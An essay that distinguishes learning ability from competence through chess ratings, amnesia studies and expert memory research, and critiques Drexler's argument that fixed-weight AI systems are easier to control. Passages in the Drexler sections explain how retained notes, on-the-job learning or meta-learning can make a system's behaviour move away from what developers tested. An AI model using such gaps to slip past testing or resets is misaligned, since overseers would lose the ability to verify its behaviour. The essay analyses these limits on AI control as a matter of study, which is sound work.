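# Learning ability and competence in comparisons of human and machine intelligence

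## Two meanings of "intelligent"

People call one another intelligent for two different qualities, learning ability and competence. Learning ability is the capacity to gain new skill or knowledge from experience, regardless of what one can already do. Competence is what a person or system can do now, including the skill and knowledge built up through practice or training. A six-year-old who first sees a chessboard in the morning and plays a sensible game by evening shows intelligence in the sense of learning ability, even though the child can't yet give reliable advice on a difficult position. People may also call an old engineer intelligent for being able to tell from a drawing which beam will fail. That is competence, and the engineer has it even after ten years without learning a new method.

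Confusing learning ability with competence does little harm in ordinary life, because people who learn quickly usually end up knowing a lot. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that it does real harm when the subject is machines. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) weighs six rival definitions for comparing people with AI systems, including learning efficiency, and warns that using one word for two concepts causes misunderstandings. Chen cites as a precedent the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's work on "probability". Carnap found that scholars who disagreed about the word were using it for two different notions, the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and the relative frequency of an event in the long run, and that no broader notion covered both. Chen still hopes for a single definition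 of intelligence, but Carnap kept the two notions of probability separate, and the same treatment suits learning ability and competence.

Comparing two learners requires three more terms. Prior knowledge is whatever a learner has before the first trial of a task, whether inherited, built in or learned earlier. Experience is the learner's subsequent practice on the task, measured in games, examples, actions or hours. Learning efficiency is skill gained per unit of experience. An efficiency figure is meaningless without its unit, because a child may need fewer games but many more hours than a computer program to learn the same opening.

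### The learning curve

These terms can be related using a graph with skill on the vertical axis and experience on the horizontal. The curve's starting height reflects prior knowledge, its slope is learning efficiency, and its current height is competence. Learning ability can only be inferred from the slope, after accounting for anything else that might have made the curve steep.

Most learning curves rise fast and then flatten. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom expressed this as a simple law, which *Deep knowledge tracing with learning curves* gives as Y = aX^(−b).

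Here Y is the error rate, or the cost of completing the task, X is the number of earlier trials, a is the difficulty of the skill and b is the learning rate. If b is 0.5, a learner halves the error rate by going from one trial to four, and halves it again by reaching sixteen. Other researchers prefer exponential or S-shaped curves, but in all of these models performance improves with practice.

### The Elo scale

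Chess ratings put numbers on the vertical axis. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that the United States Chess Federation has used since 1960 and the World Chess Federation since 1970. Nobody can measure a player's strength directly, so Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, inferred it from results against opponents of known rating. He assumed that a player's performances vary around an average level, and set one standard deviation equal to 200 points. About two-thirds of a player's performances then fall within 200 points of the average.

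On Elo's scale, novices are rated below 1200, the best class of ordinary amateurs between 1800 and 2000, most national masters between 2200 and 2400, and contenders for the world championship above 2600. The numbers are arbitrary and only the differences between them are meaningful, so, as with degrees Celsius, it makes no sense to call a player with 2200 points 22% better than one with 1800.

Differences convert into expected scores. The notes for the University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024) derive the usual formula:

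E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, so E is the average points per game, not the chance of winning. An E of 0.75 could mean three wins in four games, or two wins and two draws. Equal players have D = 0 and expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 rating points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 10/11, or about 0.91. Every 400 rating points of advantage multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost by ten. Elo's own table, based on the normal curve, gives 0.92 for a lead of 400, a difference too small to matter here.

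The formula predicts results fairly well. Berg's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* tested it on about 2.1 million games between players rated at least 2000. Playing white was worth about 35 rating points, which the formula does not account for, and players facing a much stronger opponent scored slightly better than it predicts.

After an event, a player's new rating is the old rating plus K times the difference between actual and expected score. K is a constant, between 10 and 32 in Elo's day. The formula does not include hours of practice. K is the closest the system comes to accounting for learning, since Elo suggested setting it higher for players whose strength changes quickly, so that their ratings catch up sooner. A rating therefore measures only competence. A twelve-year-old and a fifty-year-old with 2200 points have the same standing, however long each took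 to get there.

### Two invented players

Suppose that player A's rating after a given number of hours of practice is 1000 + 300·log10(hours), and player B's is 1000 + 400·log10(hours). Both are rated 1000 after the first hour, and each tenfold increase in practice then adds 300 points to A's rating and 400 to B's.

| Hours of practice | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1000 | 1000 |
| 10 | 1300 | 1400 |
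| 100 | 1600 | 1800 |
| 1,000 | 1900 | 2200 |
| 10,000 | 2200 | 2600 |

A has practised for 10,000 hours and has a chess rating of 2200. B has practised for 100 hours and has a rating of 1800. If they played now, A should score about 0.91 points a game. But B needs only 1,000 hours of practice in total to reach 2200, a tenth of A's total. After 10,000 hours, B would be rated 2600. A would need more than 215,000 hours to reach that rating, or about 74 years of practising eight hours a day. A is the better player and B is the better learner, and no further fact about their chess would settle which of them should be called more intelligent.

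The players' current rates of improvement are a misleading measure of how fast they learn. This week B is gaining about 1.7 points an hour and A about 0.013, a ratio of about 130 to one, but most of that gap comes from their different positions on their learning curves. When A had practised for 100 hours, A was gaining 1.3 points an hour, so at equal experience B's advantage is four to three.

Prior knowledge can also make a slower learner look quicker. Suppose player C is an expert at shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, and has a rating of 1400 + 300·log10(hours). C learns at the same rate as A but starts 400 points higher. After 100 hours, C is rated 2000 and should average 0.76 points a game against a B with the same practice. B does not catch up until both have practised for 10,000 hours. A teacher who looked only at the results after 100 hours would think C was the quicker learner.

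These curves are invented, but they belong to the same family as Newell and Rosenbloom's law. Against an opponent of fixed strength, the ratio of points lost to points won is proportional to hours^(−0.75) for A and hours^(−1) for B, so b is 0.75 for A and 1 for B.

Real learners may differ less in slope than A and B do. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found that general chemistry students varied widely in initial knowledge, with the middle half of the class between 54% and 69%, but that their learning curves were nearly parallel. When curves are parallel, the students who finish ahead are mostly the ones who began ahead. *Motor Skills Enhance Procedural Memory Formation and Protect against Age-Related Decline* found that people in the high-intelligence group performed better from the start on a finger-tapping task but learned no faster on the first day. Piano players started higher and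 also learned faster, which suggests that prior knowledge can change the slope of a curve as well as its starting point. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* reports four experiments on learning sequences of movements without deliberate effort. No participant was consistently better at learning than the others, although the same people differed clearly in working memory and processing speed.

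Tapping and movement sequences are very different from chess or law, so it would be rash to conclude that everyone learns everything at the same rate. But the results do undermine the habit of inferring fast learning from high competence. To make that inference, people need to know how competent someone was at the start, and they rarely know this when they judge intelligence in everyday life.

### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

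Psychologists have used both meanings for a century. Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy definitions in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*. Herbert Woodrow's, "the capacity to acquire capacity", describes learning ability. V. A. C. Henmon's, from 1921, includes both meanings: "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." Among the computer scientists, Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" is competence, while Roger Schank held that intelligence means getting better over time. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and regard learning as implicit because it helps an agent succeed. But by this definition, an agent that already knew all the environments would do at least as well as one that had to learn them.

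Woodrow's phrase leaves open what the new capacity is for. Thorndike (1920) illustrated this problem with a short scene. A man named Smith says that intelligence is the ability to learn. Someone asks, "To learn what?", and Smith replies that he means anything at all. A teacher then mentions one of the slowest boys at Latin he ever knew. A claim about learning ability, like one about learning efficiency, therefore has to specify the task.

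The ambiguity also affects intelligence tests. An essay from Genetics and Human Agency on David Wechsler, who devised a widely used adult test, argues that an IQ score measures a person's ability at the time of testing. It compares the score to the number of suitcases now in a trunk, rather than the number the trunk could hold.

The psychologist Raymond Cattell made the best-known attempt to separate the two. *Hebb and Cattell* (Brown, 2016) quotes his 1943 definitions. Cattell defined fluid ability as a general power to perceive relations between things, new or old, which grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. He defined crystallized ability as long-established habits of discrimination in a particular field, which originally required fluid ability but no longer do. In a 1941 letter, he compared crystallized ability to a dead coral formation, whose outline shows how far the living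 growth once reached.

Cattell later described the link between them as investment, meaning that people apply their fluid ability to some fields and not others, and develop crystallized skill in the fields they choose. Effort, motivation and interest determine which fields those are, according to *Raymond Cattell's investment theory* (2014), so two people with equal fluid ability may end up with very different knowledge, one in science and the other in music. Crystallized skill also helps with later learning. A child from a home rich in knowledge can apply some of it to a new task, while a child without that background has to reason the task out from the beginning. An early head start may therefore make later learning curves, like those in the chess example, steeper.

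Fluid and crystallized intelligence correspond poorly to learning ability and competence. Fluid intelligence is reasoning on new problems, which a person can do without lasting learning. Someone might solve an unfamiliar puzzle in ten minutes, forget the solution overnight and need another ten minutes the next day, which would show good fluid reasoning but no improvement with practice. The finger-tappers, by contrast, improved steadily at a task that requires very little reasoning. Competence is broader than crystallized ability because it includes whatever a person can do now, such as an engineer's ability to work through a problem that no habit covers. Cattell allowed for this in saying that intelligence tests measure the combined results of both abilities at every age.

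The distinction has a closer precursor in the work of the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb. Brown concludes from their letters that Cattell took the core of the theory from Hebb, though Cattell maintained to the end that he had reached it independently. Hebb had tested patients after brain surgery and wanted to explain why injury in adulthood could leave vocabulary high while other abilities fell. He proposed that people may need intellectual power to produce a better response for the first time, but not to retain it. In 1942 he described the contrast as one between "capacity to develop new patterns of response and the functioning of those already developed".

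## Drexler's argument that learning and competence come apart

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, distinguishes learning from competence in software, much as Hebb did in describing injured brains. He argues in under three pages of *Reframing Superintelligence* that standard definitions of "superintelligence" conflate the two.

### Definitions based on performance

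Drexler begins with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (Good, 1966). Drexler regards the definition in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* as parallel. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Bostrom's definition, which covers intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many general domains. Both definitions compare what a machine can do with what the most capable adults can do, without specifying how the machine acquired its abilities or whether it is still improving.

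Drexler objects that this isn't what people mean by intelligence. The child and the expert in his examples differ in the same way as the six-year-old chess player and the old engineer.

The word "conflate" doesn't quite fit the definitions themselves, because a definition that mentions only performance simply leaves learning out. Readers conflate the two when they assume that a machine with superhuman performance must also keep learning. Drexler is really criticizing that assumption, and later in the section he says that people tacitly suppose that exercising a competence entails learning.

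One can also read Good's definition as including learning, because mastering a new branch of mathematics is an intellectual activity. A machine that knew every existing subject but could not learn new ones would fall behind ordinary students in any new subject, so it would not surpass people in all their intellectual activities.

In an earlier essay, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the "latent intelligence", or learning ability, of a small lizard, which can't play draughts at all. People could then build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate the Newton machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine.

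Good's 1966 definition has no such stage of education. He argued that designing machines is one of the intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The designer doesn't have to learn anything for this to work, because the improvement appears in the next machine.

Drexler builds on the same point in section 3.4 of the report, where he treats the ability to learn as one capability among others. People distinguish learning to program from programming a machine, because learning changes the person's brain and programming changes the machine. Drexler sees no need for that distinction in computing. Developing a capability means building a system that has it, and the system that builds it can stay unchanged. For example, a program that trains a translation network need not be able to translate, either before or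 after the training.

This stretches the ordinary meaning of learning. A program that builds a translator has not gained the skill of translating, just as a coach who trains a champion has not become a champion. The whole collection of programs has gained that skill, because it now includes a translator. Section 3.4 is also in tension with the complaint about definitions, because if learning is a capability, then a definition that requires superhuman performance at every intellectual task already requires superhuman learning.

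### The expert who cannot form new memories

Drexler uses a thought experiment to show that even a person can be competent without being able to learn. An expert in science, engineering or AI research solves problems brilliantly. A drug or a neurological defect then stops the expert from forming long-term memories. Drexler says we would still recognise the expert's intelligence.

Drexler has made this point in three versions of different strength. In the 2019 report, he considers blocking only long-term memories. In a 2018 talk at the conference EA Global, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he said that the brain's capacity to learn could in principle be turned off. His later essay *Why intelligence isn't a thing* cites anterograde amnesia, a medical condition in which a person can no longer form new memories of facts and events. He writes that an adult with this condition might show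 great expertise "yet learn nothing".

The best-studied patient with anterograde amnesia is Henry Molaison, known until his death as H.M. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed most of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from both sides of Molaison's brain to treat severe epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner described the result in 1957. Molaison's IQ was 112, up from 104 before the operation, but he scored 67 on a memory scale with an average of 100. When Milner examined him in April 1955, he gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, two years too young.

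So the test scores support Drexler. Molaison could still converse, do arithmetic and solve crosswords, and he could repeat a short string of digits about as well as other people. Later researchers have questioned whether his abilities survived completely. Donald MacKay and colleagues reported in 1998 that he was worse than comparison subjects at explaining the two meanings of ambiguous sentences. But nobody disputes that he kept a great deal of competence after a severe loss of memory.

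Molaison had been a manual worker, so we can learn little about brilliance from his case. The English musician Clive Wearing is a closer match for Drexler's expert. An infection left Wearing with profound amnesia in 1985, yet he could still read music, play the piano and conduct.

Such a patient can still learn some things, however. In 1962 Milner reported an experiment in which Molaison traced the outline of a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror. His errors fell over three days of practice, although each day he had no memory of doing the task before. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that other amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words as fast as healthy people did, and still had the skill three months later.

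Molaison even learned some new facts. Brian Skotko and colleagues gave him crosswords in 2004 and found that he could learn to match clues about events after his 1953 operation with answers he had known before it. One clue asked for the childhood disease that the Salk vaccine prevents. Molaison already knew about polio and could connect the newer vaccine to it. He did not improve when both the clue and the answer dated from after the operation. His prior knowledge made some new learning possible, much as Cattell thought that crystallized skill helps with later learning.

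People with amnesia can therefore be competent without one kind of learning, the ability to store facts and events for later recall. They aren't examples of people who perform without any learning, and there may be no such people.

The condition also shows where competence starts to depend on memory. Molaison once kept the number 584 in mind for about fifteen minutes by working out sums with its digits. A minute after his attention moved elsewhere, he had forgotten both the number and that anyone had asked him to remember it. An engineer with this condition might spot a weak beam in a drawing at once, but could hardly lead a two-year bridge project, where each day's work depends on what the team found out the week before. Drexler's example of an expert who gives brilliant solutions to problems is convincing as long as each problem can be solved in one sitting.

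### A trained agent without rewards

Drexler's main example from computing is reinforcement learning, a way of training a program by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. In one of the simplest versions, each adjustment is:

new θ = old θ + α · R · ∇log π(a | s)

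Here θ is the program's weights, s is the situation, a is the action taken and R is the reward. π(a | s) is the probability that the program chooses a in s, ∇log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, and α is a small number that sets the size of the step. A positive reward makes the action more likely next time.

Suppose a game-playing program chooses move A in a certain position half the time, and that A usually wins. After thousands of games, it may choose A 98% of the time. The developers then fix θ and release the program. It plays using only π(a | s), which does not contain R, so it still chooses A 98% of the time without receiving any rewards.

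Drexler concludes that reward shapes behaviour during training but plays no role in performance. In section 18 of the report, he adds that people often misread the word "reward". It means a signal to the training algorithm, which a trained agent need not want or seek. He cites agents that DeepMind trained on many Atari games at once. The games' scores differed so much in scale that researchers couldn't add them up as if they measured one kind of value, and had to adjust them continually to keep them useful for training.

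### Humans and AI systems compared

The section's table lists four differences.

| What is compared | Humans | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Link between performing and learning | The two are unified | Developers can separate them |
| Source of experience | One person's own life, one event after another | Many copies at work at the same time, with their records pooled |
| Whether acting brings learning | Always | Optional |
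| How knowledge passes to others | Teaching and study | Copying the software |

The column for humans has to describe healthy people, because Drexler's own amnesic expert is an exception to "unified". *Why intelligence isn’t a thing* says explicitly that action and learning are always combined in normal humans.

Drexler uses self-driving cars as his model of pooled experience. A human driver learns mostly from their own driving. A manufacturer can collect recordings from a whole fleet, train a new version of the driving software on them and send it to every car, so experience accumulates faster as the fleet grows. He argues that a car that learned only from its own journeys could not compete in performance or safety.

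"Optional" means that developers can decide whether a system learns from what it does. A system can also learn without acting, as when developers train a language model on text that people have written.

The contrast is starkest in knowledge transfer. Drexler estimates that learning elementary mathematics takes millions of person-years every year, because each child has to start again, while copying a trained program takes only as long as a download. But a download normally copies the whole system. A pianist can learn Greek and still play the piano, but a company that wants to add one model's Greek to another model usually can't copy just that part and has to do further training. People also share more of their experience than the table implies, through books and schools. Drexler allows for this by saying that people can share detailed experience only to a limited extent.

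### What Drexler concludes from the distinction

For Drexler, the separation of learning from competence matters most because it makes machines easier to control. If a machine can be competent without continuing to learn, each released version can be fixed. Developers can test it before release, find the routine errors, collect reports of rare ones and correct them in the next version. If competence always came with learning, any capable machine would keep changing, and tests might be a poor guide to its behaviour months later.

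A fixed program is easier to test than a changing one, but it can still be unpredictable. It can have a fault that no test revealed, and every copy will have the same fault. Even if its weights never change, a program may also behave differently from day to day if the harness, the software around it, lets it keep notes.

Drexler also concludes that high competence does not require a self-modifying agent, one that pursues goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better. He calls it a mistake to assume by default that AI improves through self-modification. In his alternative, comprehensive AI services, many systems each do a bounded task, and some of them develop new systems. Together, these systems could reach superhuman ability at everything, including AI research, without any single system doing everything or modifying itself.

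Drexler's favourite example in the talk was translation. A system that translated books superbly would need a great deal of knowledge about history, chemistry and human motives. It would still be a mathematical function that turns one string of characters into another, and Drexler doesn't consider that an agent.

The distinction between learning and competence supports only half of this conclusion. It shows that a highly competent system need not modify itself, but not that such a system pursues no goals. Drexler calls a self-driving car with fixed weights an agent because it plans and acts, while hardly anyone would call a spam filter an agent, even one that retrains itself every night. Drexler also doesn't present his alternative as a guarantee of safety. He writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that somebody will probably build unsafe agents unless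 others actively prevent it.

### Three claims of different strength

Drexler moves between a conceptual claim, an engineering claim and a forecast, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The conceptual claim is that a system can have either learning ability or competence with little or none of the other. One clear example of each is enough to establish this. A chess program with fixed weights is competent but does not learn, so it plays its thousandth game exactly as well as its first. A newborn child, or a learning algorithm that has not yet seen any data, can learn but has almost no competence. The claim does not depend on whether amnesia exists or whether companies sell machines that learn continuously.

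Drexler's engineering claim is that developers usually keep learning and competence separate, which he calls "simply standard practice". This describes an industry at a particular time, and exceptions don't refute it. A reader commenting on the blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) of the report said that most AI systems at the time did learn first and work afterwards, but that financial companies were already using online learning, in which a system keeps training on new data while in use. The reader added that Google might one day train its translation system continuously on new conversations.

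That comment accepts the engineering claim but casts doubt on the forecast that developers will go on separating learning from competence. Drexler makes a similar forecast in section 16, where he expects centralised learning from pooled experience to dominate the development of advanced AI agents. His reasons are economic. Pooling gives more data, spreads the cost of training over every copy and allows testing before release. These are good reasons to train centrally, but they don't show that a centrally trained system will do no further learning of its own. A company could train a model on the experience of a million users and then let each copy adapt to one of them.

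Drexler has since described the separation more cautiously. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* sums up current practice as "train, then deploy" and says that this pattern "can be maintained wherever it is useful". This describes an option people have, and Drexler explicitly declines to make predictions in the essay. The exact wording may not be significant, because he explains that the AI model Claude summarised his earlier articles and that he then steered and edited the result. Still, the claim that people can maintain the separation is easier to defend than a forecast that they will. It leaves open how often people will find the separation useful, which is the question critics of the report have concentrated on.

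### The objection from usefulness

At the 2018 talk, an audience member asked whether a system with both general learning and universal competence would be more useful, or more competitive, than a system with only one of them. The questioner suggested that, if so, agents might be more useful too.

Drexler replied that agents are fine, but that their kind and scope matter. He found it very plausible that researchers would develop general learning algorithms, including ones that choose or invent other algorithms for a particular task. But a learning algorithm has to be trained to do something. He asked the audience to imagine one system gaining competence in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the control of tennis-playing robots. He asked what its reward function would be, and why anyone would think of all this as one task. He thought it made more sense to treat it as many tasks, each of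 which a service could perform. One service could learn a user's wishes in detail, and others could carry out plans, first offering the user options if the stakes were high.

This reply is weaker now in one respect, because developers have found a single objective that covers both chemistry and Greek, which is predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In the 2023 online discussion *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a commenter observed that GPT-4 was more unified than one would have expected from Drexler's writing. GPT-4 undermines Drexler's expectation that broad competence would come from many specialised systems, but it is not a counterexample to the distinction between learning and competence. OpenAI trained it first and released it with fixed weights, so it combined many competences in one system while keeping training and use separate.

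Drexler also missed part of the question. The questioner asked whether learning and competence are more valuable together, and Drexler answered that nobody could sensibly train one system on everything. Someone could accept that answer and still want a system that does a single job and improves at it while working.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, put the objection more forcefully. He argued that a system able to pick up new tasks as rapidly as people do would be more efficient, because nobody would have to keep retraining it. Such a system would no longer look like one of Drexler's services. Ngo added that meta-learning, in which a system learns how to learn, is very important and doesn't fit naturally into Drexler's model.

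Ngo used the writing of his own post as an example of work that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and that impression kept changing as he wrote. Ngo's point was about splitting a job between services, but his example also counts against separating performance from learning. Someone who could not revise their understanding of the subject while writing would write a worse essay, so a system that can't learn as it works is less competent at work of this kind.

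Meta-learning, the example Drexler relies on, creates a further difficulty. In section 18 he cites two 2016 papers, by Yan Duan and colleagues and by Jane Wang and colleagues, as uses of reinforcement learning to develop learning algorithms. Both teams trained networks on many related tasks, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers then fixed the weights and gave the networks new machines. The networks tried several, found the ones that paid well and kept playing those. This required information about what each pull had paid, so the researchers included the latest reward in the networks' input.

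This trained agent needed reward to perform, and it learned with its weights fixed. It is an exception to Drexler's statement, ordinarily true, that trained agents exercise their competences without receiving reward. He could reply, in the spirit of section 3.4, that this network's competence is learning about slot machines. That would preserve the conceptual claim but weaken the argument about control, which assumes that a fixed version's abilities stay as they were when the developers tested it. If a system's tested skill is picking up new skills, its developers can't have tested everything it will later be able to do.

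Alexander's review raised the problem of jobs with few past examples to train on, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. According to Alexander, Drexler agrees that such jobs may require new kinds of AI that can learn "on the fly", but maintains that these could still be services rather than agents. Alexander thought that if services turned out to be less effective than agents, people would eventually come under pressure to build agents, and he wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed.

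Drexler's best available answer is in section 12 of the report, where his list of controls includes restarting a system from a saved state to limit what information it retains. A system could then learn during a job and return to its tested state afterwards. It would still be very capable, but it would lose what it had learned, so its owner would have to supply that information again for the next job.

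How much time resetting a system adds depends on the work. Suppose a system needs 20 hours to learn how a company keeps its accounts, and then one hour to write each report. If it keeps what it has learned, 50 reports take 70 hours. If the owner resets it after every report, they take 1,050 hours. Now suppose the first run leaves notes that a restarted system can absorb in half an hour. The total falls to 94.5 hours, which many owners might accept in return for a system that starts each job from a known state. But the developers tested the system without those notes, and the more useful the notes are, the further its behaviour may move from what the tests showed.

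## What a chess expert has acquired

Drexler argues that competence can remain after learning has stopped. If he is right, the learner must have retained something. Psychologists have studied this most closely in chess players, whose strength they can compare precisely using Elo ratings.

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a strong player himself, began this research around 1940. He showed players positions from games they didn't know and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. He found no large difference in how far ahead masters and weaker players looked. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) summarises his finding that masters considered about as many possibilities as weaker players, or perhaps slightly fewer. But masters were good at thinking of the right moves to examine, while weaker players spent much of their time on the consequences of bad ones. De Groot judged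 that the former world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

### Recalling real and scrambled positions

De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds, covered it and asked them to set it up again from memory. Grandmasters and masters put about 23 or 24 of the 25 pieces on the right squares. Players below master level did much worse.

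Chase and Simon tested whether masters simply have better memories than other people. They compared a master, a Class A player (the best class of ordinary amateurs) and a beginner on two kinds of board. Some boards showed positions from real games, and others showed the same pieces moved to random squares. Each player looked at a board for five seconds and then rebuilt it. The table shows how many pieces they placed correctly after one look. The averages for scrambled boards come from *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), which estimated them from the original graph.

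| Player | Real middle game (24–26 pieces) | Real endgame (12–15 pieces) | Scrambled middle game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Master | 16 | 8 | 2.0 |
| Class A player | 8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Beginner | 4 | 4 | 3.0 |

A chess master remembered four times as many pieces as a beginner when the position came from a real middle game, but no more than the beginner when the pieces were placed at random. A better general memory would have helped with both kinds of position.

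The master's 16 pieces were well short of the 23 or 24 in de Groot's experiment. Chase and Simon thought this was because some of their positions came from the middle of an exchange of pieces, and the master complained that he couldn't make sense of those. When they used nine calmer positions from a book of chess puzzles, the master placed 81% of the pieces correctly, the Class A player 49% and the beginner 33%. The master recognised four of these positions, but he scored only slightly better on them (83%) than on the others (79%), so he was not relying on memories of particular games.

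Three players is a very small sample, but many researchers have since found the same pattern, in chess and in other fields. *Skill and Working Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1982) describes an experiment in which the most experienced programmers recalled 18 lines of a real computer program but only six lines of a scrambled one.

### Chunks

Chase and Simon explained the master's recall by chunking. A chunk is a familiar pattern that a person remembers as one unit, the way a reader remembers "elephant" as a word rather than as eight letters. People can hold only a few chunks in short-term memory. If a master has room for about five and remembers 20 pieces, each chunk must contain about four pieces.

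Chase and Simon filmed the players' hands to find the chunks. In one task the players copied a board that stayed in view, and the researchers assumed that a player took in one chunk at each glance. Players rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces they had taken in at the same glance, so the researchers treated a longer pause in the memory task as the boundary between two chunks. Pieces that a player put down in quick succession usually defended each other, stood on neighbouring squares or were of the same kind and colour. Pieces on either side of a long pause were related in these ways little more often than chance would predict.

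Of the master's 77 chunks, 60 were ordinary patterns, namely chains of pawns, the usual arrangement around a castled king, or clusters of pieces of one colour. His first chunk in a middle-game position contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.4 for the beginner. The theory implied that both players should recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per position and the beginner 5.3, a difference that Chase and Simon could not fully explain.

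Their theory also had to account for a correction to the result for scrambled boards, on which stronger players do have a small advantage. Gobet and Simon collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group remembered more pieces from scrambled boards than the weakest group in all but one, Chase and Simon's own. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 rating points, compared with about five on real positions. Most individual experiments had been too small to detect it reliably. *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) reports that experts recalled more random material in 49 of 55 experiments, which covered music, programming and sport as well as chess. The correlation between expertise and recall of random material was 0.41, or 0.29 after a correction for unpublished studies with weak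 results.

This small advantage supports the chunking theory. Randomly placed pieces sometimes form familiar patterns, and a player who knows more patterns will recognize more of them. Some rival theories, which hold that experts remember a position by an overall description such as the name of its opening, do not easily explain the advantage, because a random position does not come from an opening. Lucky guessing is also a poor explanation, since Gobet and Simon found no sign that masters guessed more often than weaker players.

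### How many patterns a master knows

Researchers usually estimate that a master knows about 50,000 chunks, roughly the number of words an educated adult knows. Simon and his colleagues reached this figure in 1973 from computer models of recall, and meant it only as an order of magnitude. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that it was too high. If players store a pattern once and recognise it in either colour and anywhere on the board, they need far fewer patterns.

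Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested this by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions. Reflecting a board from left to right preserves every relation of attack and defence and, apart from castling, the position's value to each side, but it puts the pieces on unfamiliar squares. Recall fell from 77% to 63% for masters, and from 50% to 39% for experts, the class just below them. These figures combine boards with the original colours and boards with the colours reversed. Recall fell by about as much in a computer program that stored patterns only on particular squares.

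So a chess player's knowledge is specific even within chess. A player who remembered positions only by understanding how the pieces work together would have recalled the mirror images just as well. The experiment undermines Holding's reason for lowering the estimate, but it did not measure how many chunks anyone has. *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, by Gobet and Simon, simulated memories with 500 patterns for Class A players, 10,000 for experts and 300,000 for masters, and even the largest recalled real positions slightly less well than human masters. The estimated number of chunks depends heavily on the model, and 50,000 could be several times too low.

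### Templates

Chunking theory had two further problems. Masters forget little of a position when they do another task before rebuilding it, although such interruptions normally disrupt short-term memory. They can also look at several boards in a row and remember more than a handful of chunks would allow. *Templates in Chess Memory* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) showed this with up to five boards.

Gobet and Simon's solution was the template, a large chunk with slots for details that vary. Its core is about a dozen pieces that are nearly always in the same places in a certain type of position. One template that their computer program learned had a core of 13 pieces, including white pawns on c4 and e4 and a black bishop on g7. When the program was given a position of this type, it recognised the core and filled in five more pieces, such as the white king on g1, so that it had 18 pieces in a single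 unit. The model takes a quarter of a second to fill a slot but eight seconds to learn a new chunk. Gobet and Simon suggest that masters know several thousand templates, each of which may take hours to learn.

Templates should make masters faster at learning real positions. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, 20 players saw positions for between one and 60 seconds, and the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

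P = 100 − B·e^(−c(t−1))

P is the percentage of pieces that a player places correctly after looking for t seconds, and 100 − B is the percentage after one second. The constant c measures how quickly the player takes in the remaining pieces.

| Players | Real positions: recall after 1 second | Real positions: c | Scrambled positions: recall after 1 second | Scrambled positions: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
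| Masters | 71% | 0.435 | 19% | 0.018 |
| Experts | 34% | 0.074 | 15% | 0.012 |
| Class A | 25% | 0.033 | 9% | 0.006 |

With a c of 0.435, a master takes in about 35% of the remaining pieces each second, while a Class A player takes in about 3%. Masters therefore learn chess positions much faster, but only when the positions look like real chess. On a scrambled board, a master takes in the remaining pieces more slowly than a Class A player does on a real one. Prior knowledge makes the learning curve steeper as well as raising its starting point, as it did for the piano players in the tapping experiment.

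The exact ratios are less certain because there were only five masters, they soon had almost nothing left to learn, and the curve fits their scores loosely. Chase and Simon had also given their one master repeated looks at the same board, and he recalled no more new pieces after each further look than the weaker players did.

### Recognition and search

Players choose moves by recognition and by search, which means working through possible moves and replies before acting. According to chunking theory, a master first recognizes a familiar pattern, which brings to mind moves that tend to work in such positions, and then checks a few of them by search.

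With practice, people can come to recognize solutions they once had to search for. Chase and Ericsson describe a 1958 study of people learning gomoku, a game in which each player tries to get five stones in a row. At first the players worked out their strategies step by step, but over five weeks they came to look for patterns from which they already knew how to win. The hardest pattern was a harmless-looking group of four stones that began a winning sequence of 11 moves.

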